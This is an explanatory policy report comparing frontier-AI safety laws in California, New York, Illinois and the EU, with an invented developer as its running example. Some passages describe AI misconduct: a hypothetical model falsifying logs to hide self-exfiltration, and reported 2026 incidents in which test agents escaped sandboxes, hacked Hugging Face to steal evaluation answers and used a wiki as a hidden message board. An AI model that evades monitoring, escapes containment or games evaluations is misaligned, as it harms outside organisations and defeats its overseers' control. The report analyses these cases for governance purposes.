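Every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers, those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, also need a framework, and only they face civil penalties. If Quill, the invented AI developer, had $400 million in revenue and hid a critical safety incident, it would be breaking the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under SB 53.

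SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
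- evade the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out many harms. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that injured 40 people, the harm would be too small to count. If a criminal gang used a model to steal $2 billion but directed every step itself, the theft wouldn't count either, because the model must have acted without meaningful human oversight. Election manipulation isn't on the list. The statute also excludes the risk from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and it doesn't treat a fall in share prices as property damage.

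The EU's double materiality test covers far more kinds of harm than SB 53 does, including the dead fish downstream of Norrby's factory. But a European company decides which harms are serious enough to report, while SB 53 sets in law how large a harm must be to count.

### The duty to follow one's own framework

A large frontier developer's framework must describe its approach to ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices
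2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on the results
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
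9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

Most of these also appear in METR's list of elements common to the voluntary frameworks. That list also includes conditions for halting development or deployment, but California's doesn't, so the Seoul promise to stop when a model is too risky did not become a duty. A developer has to explain how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but doesn't have to name any result that would stop the release.

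The law also leaves the thresholds, tests and safeguards to the company. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so how strict the duty to comply is depends on what the company wrote. Suppose Quill's framework says that it will not release a dangerous model until it has stored the weights where no single employee can copy them. Quill would break the law by releasing the model before then. If the framework says only that Quill "will consider additional security where appropriate", Quill can legally release the model without storing the weights that way.

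This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. The state could insist on more detail, but the statute doesn't say how much is enough. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists the level of detail among the choices California still faces in carrying out the law.

Companies can also change their frameworks, which they must review at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. They don't need the state's permission, even to replace a strict rule with a lax one, and the statute sets no test for whether the justification is good.

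Even this limited duty would have mattered in the voluntary period, when some developers weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A large developer that did so now would risk a penalty.

### What the public sees and what only the state sees

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For a smaller developer, the report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, languages and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to meet its framework. It may put all this in a system card, the technical document that most large developers already publish with a new model.

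A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and SB 53 doesn't treat that as deployment. Large developers must instead send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. This is one of the few parts of the law that go beyond common practice, since most voluntary disclosures described products the public could already use.

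Critical safety incidents also go to Cal OES, within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
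- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not as part of a test designed to provoke this behaviour.

Only the last of these can happen before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign government stole the weights of Quill's best model and used them quietly for a year, Quill might never have to report the theft under SB 53.

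Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center accepts incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence, and the public can't obtain either under California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report on incidents, but with anonymous, combined figures. Companies may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

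SB 253, by contrast, exists to make emissions figures public. Some secrecy makes sense in AI, because a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat it. But customers and campaign groups can't pressure a company over an incident they never hear about.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 has no routine check on whether companies tell the truth. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Whistleblower protections therefore matter more than they would in a law with inspectors. Illinois has since added an audit to its version.

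SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

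But only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents count as covered employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the group. At Quill, a member of the safety team would qualify. An engineer on the sales software who happened to see a falsified test result probably would not, nor would an outside contractor. The engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects employees who report legal violations to the government, so it helps less when a danger breaks no law.

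A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, doesn't report an incident or doesn't comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, and the statute doesn't say whether a 90-day breach counts as one violation or 90. For the smallest company the penalties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, which is a small share but larger than the equivalent under SB 253.

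### One release, with dates

Suppose Quill had $800 million in revenue in 2026, which makes it a large frontier developer throughout 2027. Its framework requires two safeguards before Quill releases a model that crosses the hacking threshold described earlier. Quill must check customers' identities and store the model's weights where no single employee can copy them.

On 10 May 2027 Quill's tests show that its new model has crossed the threshold. A week later Quill's engineers start using the model to write code. No outsider has access yet, so Quill doesn't have to publish anything, but in its next quarterly summary, due on 30 June, it has to tell Cal OES about any assessment it has made of the risk from this internal use.

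By 1 June the customer checks are working, but the secure storage will not be ready until mid-September. Quill wants to release the model on 15 June. If it does so under the existing framework, it breaks the law. If the model would have brought in $20 million a month, waiting three months loses Quill $60 million in sales.

Quill can also change the framework. On 8 June its management deletes the storage condition, reasoning that theft by employees adds little to the risk. Anthropic gave a similar reason in May 2025 when it narrowed its security standard. Quill then has until 8 July to publish the new text and its justification. It can release the model on 15 June with a transparency report that summarises the test results and the steps it took under the framework.

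Quill could leave the deleted condition in the framework on its website for up to three weeks after the release, but this would be risky because its transparency report must not mislead readers about whether it followed the framework. Quill would therefore probably publish everything on 15 June. Customers and journalists would then know that Quill had dropped a safeguard a week before that safeguard would have delayed a release. Before SB 53, they might well not have found out. But Quill would owe no penalty, and the model would be on the market.

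On 2 August a Quill engineer discovers that the model has been falsifying its activity logs during ordinary coding work to hide attempts to copy itself to an outside server. Quill has to decide whether this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it does, Quill must report it to Cal OES by 17 August. If people's lives are in imminent danger, Quill must alert an authority by 3 August. If Quill concludes in good faith that the behaviour was harmless, it may send no report, and the state may never learn that Quill had to make this decision.

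### Two documents instead of one

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, arguing that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a new document for this purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain Anthropic's voluntary policy, even where it went further than the law or differed from it.

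Two months later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The commitment was in the voluntary policy, so dropping it probably didn't breach SB 53, and the law's rules on justifying changes may not have applied either. In December the company had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon such commitments as competition intensified. Anthropic did announce and explain the change, but apparently by choice.

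OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document is OpenAI's stated framework under SB 53 and also its public summary for the EU's code of practice. The older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI still describes the older document as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

In its new framework, OpenAI firmly states that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It also sorts capabilities into three tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. But the company decides what is acceptable through a "holistic judgment", and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It says it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. That sentence addresses the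 fifth matter on California's list, but OpenAI could comply with it without ever consulting anyone.

OpenAI's rules for changing its framework follow the statute closely. The legal department oversees updates, a board committee sees the material ones, and the company publishes those within 30 days, along with its reasons.

A company can reasonably keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the document the law requires. If it could be fined for missing an ambitious goal, it may stop writing such goals down, and a separate policy lets it keep experimenting. The laws also define their terms by computing power and numbers of deaths, which may not be how a safety team thinks about risk. But readers then have to compare two long documents and know which one the attorney general can enforce. The more demanding promises may also stay in the voluntary policy, which the company can drop more easily.

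SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary document, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have carried out a safeguard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the attorney general could sue. A court might also ask whether the policy counts as a framework regardless of what the company calls it, since the statute's definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

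### The first complaint

SB 53 took effect on time in January 2026. Unlike SB 253, it didn't need a regulator to write detailed rules first. The first public allegation of a breach came about five weeks later. It concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the company had not yet published its separate compliance document.

OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the campaign group that had tracked the Seoul promises, argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving OpenAI or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them.

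OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had found no such autonomy in the model. Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

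Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project noted that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. That last point seems fair whoever is right about the wording, because a rule does little to constrain a release if the company can decide what the rule means in the document announcing that release.

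The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court has ruled on the complaint. Still, an outside group was able to compare an OpenAI release with the company's published promise and allege a violation of state law, when a year earlier it could only have accused the company of breaking a promise.

### The incident that fell outside the law

A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents powered by two of its models, one of them unreleased. The agents escaped an environment that should have been isolated and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the evaluation. KQED reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own evaluation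 was the cause.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The public learned about the incident from OpenAI and outside investigators. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener has since called the gap a mistake.

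Most of the definition did not fit, because no injuries have been reported and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The clause on deception is harder to rule out. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, which isn't obviously the same as a test designed to make them deceive their developer, and an agent that can leave its test environment unnoticed might well show an increased catastrophic risk. Much depends on whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI or simply exploited a weakness that nobody was watching. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether laws of this kind required a report.

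OpenAI's compliance framework might also matter, because it states that the company runs its models in sandboxes, or isolated environments, with restricted outgoing connections by default. The attorney general could ask whether the sandbox in this test matched that description. An escape doesn't prove that OpenAI broke this commitment, since a properly built sandbox can still have an unknown flaw.

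California opened a formal investigation in August. The state served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The release describes an investigation into incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, alongside broader monitoring of whether the industry complies with California laws. The state may end up relying on SB 53, on older laws or on neither. It has not announced any penalty under SB 53.

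Attorneys general from fifteen other states, none of which had a frontier AI law, told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). They told it to preserve its records and asked it to stop running this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could do so safely. SB 53 gives California no power to order anything like that. After an incident, general laws against deceptive business practices and data breaches may therefore be more useful to states than the new disclosure laws, although the general laws don't make a company publish its safety practices beforehand.

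OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By then, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes.

### What New York and Illinois copied and added

New York and Illinois took most of the text of their laws from California's. They use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same definition of catastrophic risk, and they require a framework to cover the same ten matters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a common regulatory template for the states.

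New York weakened its RAISE Act before settling on a final text. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the final text cut these to $1 million and $3 million and no longer requires a company to publish its safety plan before releasing a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment with the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026.

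| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
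| Fees | None | A share of the office's costs | A share of the agency's costs |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Power to write rules | Only to accept equivalent federal incident rules | General, including new reporting duties | No general power in the act |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

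New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. If Quill reached that point on 2 August 2027, its reports to those states would be due on 5 August, 12 days before its report to California. Quill would probably send all three at once, so the 72-hour deadline would in effect apply to California too. Three days may be too short to understand what happened, but all three laws let a developer amend its report later.

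The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement only identifies the company, its main owners and its contact people. Registration is therefore not a safety licence, because the act gives the office no grounds for refusing a developer whose model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. If Quill never registered, the penalty would be $365,000 a year, less than 0.05% of its revenue.

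New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed, so anyone can check whether each of them has a framework. These lists solve a problem with California's climate laws, for which the California Air Resources Board has no reliable list of covered companies. SB 53 doesn't create a public list of developers.

New York's office has the most room to make its law stricter. It can write regulations and consider new duties, such as reports on what a company learned after an incident. New York also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten matters, while California requires only a description of their approach. In New York, unlike in California, a developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. With these powers, New York could eventually reject the sort of sentence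 that says a company "may" consult experts.

This depends on the office doing its work on time, though. The office decides the form of the disclosure statement, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives 1 January 2027 as the start of the registration duty. CARB's experience with SB 253 suggests that a legal duty can start well before the regulator is ready.

Illinois's main addition is the yearly audit, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini says is a first for a US state AI law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. This should make models easier to compare, but companies that use the same file format may still set different thresholds. The first CSRD reports showed a similar problem with transition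 plans.

New York and Illinois also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion might not be reportable there either. On 4 September 2026, Wiener and fellow legislators Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois responded to the intrusion by calling on the leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). This would be another voluntary commitment.

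## How does the EU's voluntary Code of Practice acquire legal force?

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes one way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act, a binding EU law from 2024. Those duties apply whether or not a developer signs the Code. A developer that doesn't sign has to convince the European Commission in some other way that it complies.

### The duties behind the Code

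Since 2 August 2025, any company that brings a new general-purpose model to the EU market has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train.

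Article 55 of the Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, roughly those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws, though the developer can contest this. The duties have no revenue threshold, so Quill, the invented AI developer, would face them even with revenue of $400 million, which is too low for California to fine it.

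The threshold may soon cover too many models. The experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to use its power to update the threshold and to consider tests based on capabilities.

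Article 56 made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for having a code of practice written by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August, the Commission could impose its own common rules, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. Developers that disliked a draft therefore had a reason to keep negotiating.

### What a signature changes

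Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives developers of models with systemic risk three ways to show that they comply. They can follow an approved code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once that standard is published, they can follow it instead and will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. They can also use "alternative adequate means", which the Commission will assess.

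If Quill signs the Code and a competitor doesn't, Quill can show how it kept each of the ten commitments in the safety chapter, while the competitor has to design and defend its own system. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty.

The competitor's system will probably look much like the Code anyway, because the AI Office has no other approved description to compare it with. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, says the office's first formal questions show that it expects companies to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

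A company that signs the Code can still face enforcement. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Breaking the Code isn't automatically illegal, because the Commission can fine a company only for violating the Act. Under SB 53, by contrast, a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the statute directly.

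The UK's "comply or explain" rule for TCFD reporting is a closer parallel. But companies could satisfy that rule by explaining why they had not complied, whereas a developer that departs from the Code must still meet the legal duty behind it.

### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, including developers, academics, civil society groups and representatives of EU governments, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text was due in May but appeared on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the duties began. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and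 security, covers only models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter shrank from sixteen commitments in the third draft to ten in the final text. Early drafts required every developer covered by the chapter to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft made this optional. The final text requires developers to consider whether their models threaten fundamental rights, but only four risks are compulsory in every assessment.

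### From framework to release

Suppose Quill has signed the Code and wants to release its hacking-capable model in the EU in June 2027. It first needs a framework, much like the one it already has. METR, the testing non-profit, wrote an example framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code and, to a lesser extent, on METR's own list of elements that companies' voluntary policies share (METR (2025)). METR was able to combine the two sources in one document, which suggests that they overlap considerably.

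The Code's "systemic risk tiers" are largely the same as the capability thresholds in the voluntary frameworks. They must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current capabilities. Quill must describe the safeguards each tier would need. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed.

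Next, Quill identifies the risks, four of which are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. SB 53 covers versions of the first three but not manipulation. Quill must also consider other dangers, such as those to public health, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies. A risk doesn't have to meet a fixed threshold of deaths or dollar damage to count.

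Quill then analyses each risk. Its tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing, which might reveal abilities that nobody thought to look for. Unlike several of the voluntary frameworks, the Code also requires tests that draw out a model's full capabilities. Quill then has to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, although a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough.

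Quill must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that users manage to get around. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code therefore includes the Seoul promise to stop when a model is too dangerous, although California left it out. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause training, but it has signed the Code, so it still formally has a stopping rule.

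Each signatory writes its own test of acceptable risk, so the strictness of that rule depends partly on the company. Stelling and colleagues had found that the voluntary frameworks were weak at defining acceptable risk, and the Code requires companies to define it but doesn't set a threshold. Quill still has to justify its threshold to the AI Office, which can disagree because the Act itself requires developers to reduce systemic risks. California's attorney general can check whether Quill followed its framework but has no clear basis for objecting that the framework is too lax.

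Safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Quill must also name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders. There is a sensible exception for models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

The Code also goes further than most company policies on who is responsible inside the company. At a large signatory, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for companies, focuses on this division of roles because this is where clarification is most needed.

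### What Quill has to report

Quill must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. The report is like the system cards developers already publish, but more detailed. Quill must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must also include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and its general plans for developing the model over the next six months. If the AI Office believes Quill is acting in good faith, Quill may submit a shorter interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. Quill must update the report at least every six months while the model is among Quill's most capable, unless little has changed.

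In the California example, Quill deleted a condition about secure storage from its framework on 8 June and released the model a week later. Under the Code, Quill would send the AI Office the new framework within five business days, with a changelog explaining the deletion. It might also have to wait another week to release the model. The Code calls for a finished framework at least two weeks before release, but it is unclear whether that applies to updates. Quill would also have to show in its Model Report why the model is acceptably safe without secure storage.

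Quill doesn't need the AI Office's approval, so it could still go ahead. The office could then test the model or have Quill ordered to add the safeguard.

The Code also requires external evaluation, which is a form of assurance. Before releasing a model, Quill has to involve independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or Quill can't find anyone qualified. After release, it has to give outside researchers free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. It can't retaliate against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally can't block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation.

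Serious incidents have fixed deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
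| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the cause is due within 60 days after the incident ends.

This list is much broader than California's, as the second row shows. A cyberattack counts even if nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not meet California's reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU of it under the AI Act, according to coverage linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Companies don't have to file incident reports for near misses, but a near miss can require a company to revise its Model Report.

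### A regulator that sees more and a public that sees less

California requires developers to publish most of their documents, while the EU has developers submit them to the regulator. Under SB 53, anyone can read Quill's framework and transparency report, apart from the redactions. Under the Code, the AI Office gets the framework unredacted and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect both. Quill has to publish summaries of them only "as necessary".

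An advantage of the European arrangement is that Quill can tell the AI Office exactly how it protects its weights, which it could hardly publish. A regulator with the raw test samples can also notice a badly designed test that a polished summary would hide. The drawback is less outside pressure, and if the AI Office has too few staff to read the reports closely, nobody else can do it.

For companies that operate in both the EU and California, the two systems partly compensate for each other. For example, Europeans can read the framework that California requires OpenAI to publish.

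### Who signed and who refused

The Code had 26 signatories at the start of August 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only part of it. Some small firms on an earlier version of the list, such as Accexible and Cyber Institute, were no longer there. Their absence matters little for safety, since the safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were still on the list.

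Meta refused to sign the Code, but it still has to comply with the AI Act. According to Newswav, Meta objected that the Code would hold back innovation and considered Europe's approach to AI misguided. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list of signatories either.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, because it considered the copyright provisions an overreach. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency. Its choice is a little surprising, since the safety chapter is the most demanding of the three and xAI received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

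IBM signed the whole Code although it still hadn't published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. It may not need a framework under the Code unless it develops a model with systemic risk. A signature is therefore weak evidence of a company's safety practices, and the AI Office has to look at what the company does.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, the same type of package it had used to cut back the CSRD. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as hiring. CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

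The delay did not apply to the duties for general-purpose models or to the Commission's power to enforce them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was still under negotiation, explains that the Commission had tied the proposed delay to whether technical standards for high-risk systems were ready. Developers of general-purpose models already had the Code, so they could not easily argue that they lacked guidance on how to comply. The Code may therefore have helped protect the duties from delay, although the small number of companies affected probably helped too.

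### The first months of enforcement

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For Quill, with $800 million in revenue, the maximum would be $24 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to a formal request, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

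The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions concerned protection against model theft, access for external evaluators, and how companies monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen would not name the recipients and said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

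The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Commission took a sharper tone in September, after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a small Austrian wiki as a message board. OpenAI had filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before confirming it publicly. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen adds that such an order would normally follow a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

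In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked outside organisations during tests. It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the companies' replies, and it has not announced a fine under these rules.

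Any case might take years. Draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

Staffing is another constraint. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, and the advocacy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November 2026, Pour Demain and other groups warned EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. The letter called for the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results.

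The two companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both sets of attacks happened during tests and that legal experts doubt the Act covers them. Stanciuc's article gives the opposing view, that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Code seems to support the second view, since its signatories agreed to manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development. But a voluntary code can't extend the law it helps companies comply with. The Commission's case is probably stronger for models already on the EU market at the time of the tests. One of the two models in OpenAI's test was unreleased, and if the exemption covers it, the Commission may have no way to punish a breach of the commitments made under the Code about that model.

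## Who reads the reports, and who checks them?

Companies write climate reports mainly for investors, who can act on what they read. A pension fund that thinks Norrby, the invented washing machine maker, has underestimated its flood risk can compare it with other manufacturers, sell its shares or vote against a director. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their frameworks on their websites, but it doesn't give any group of readers similar power over the developers.

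### Who could play the investors' part for AI

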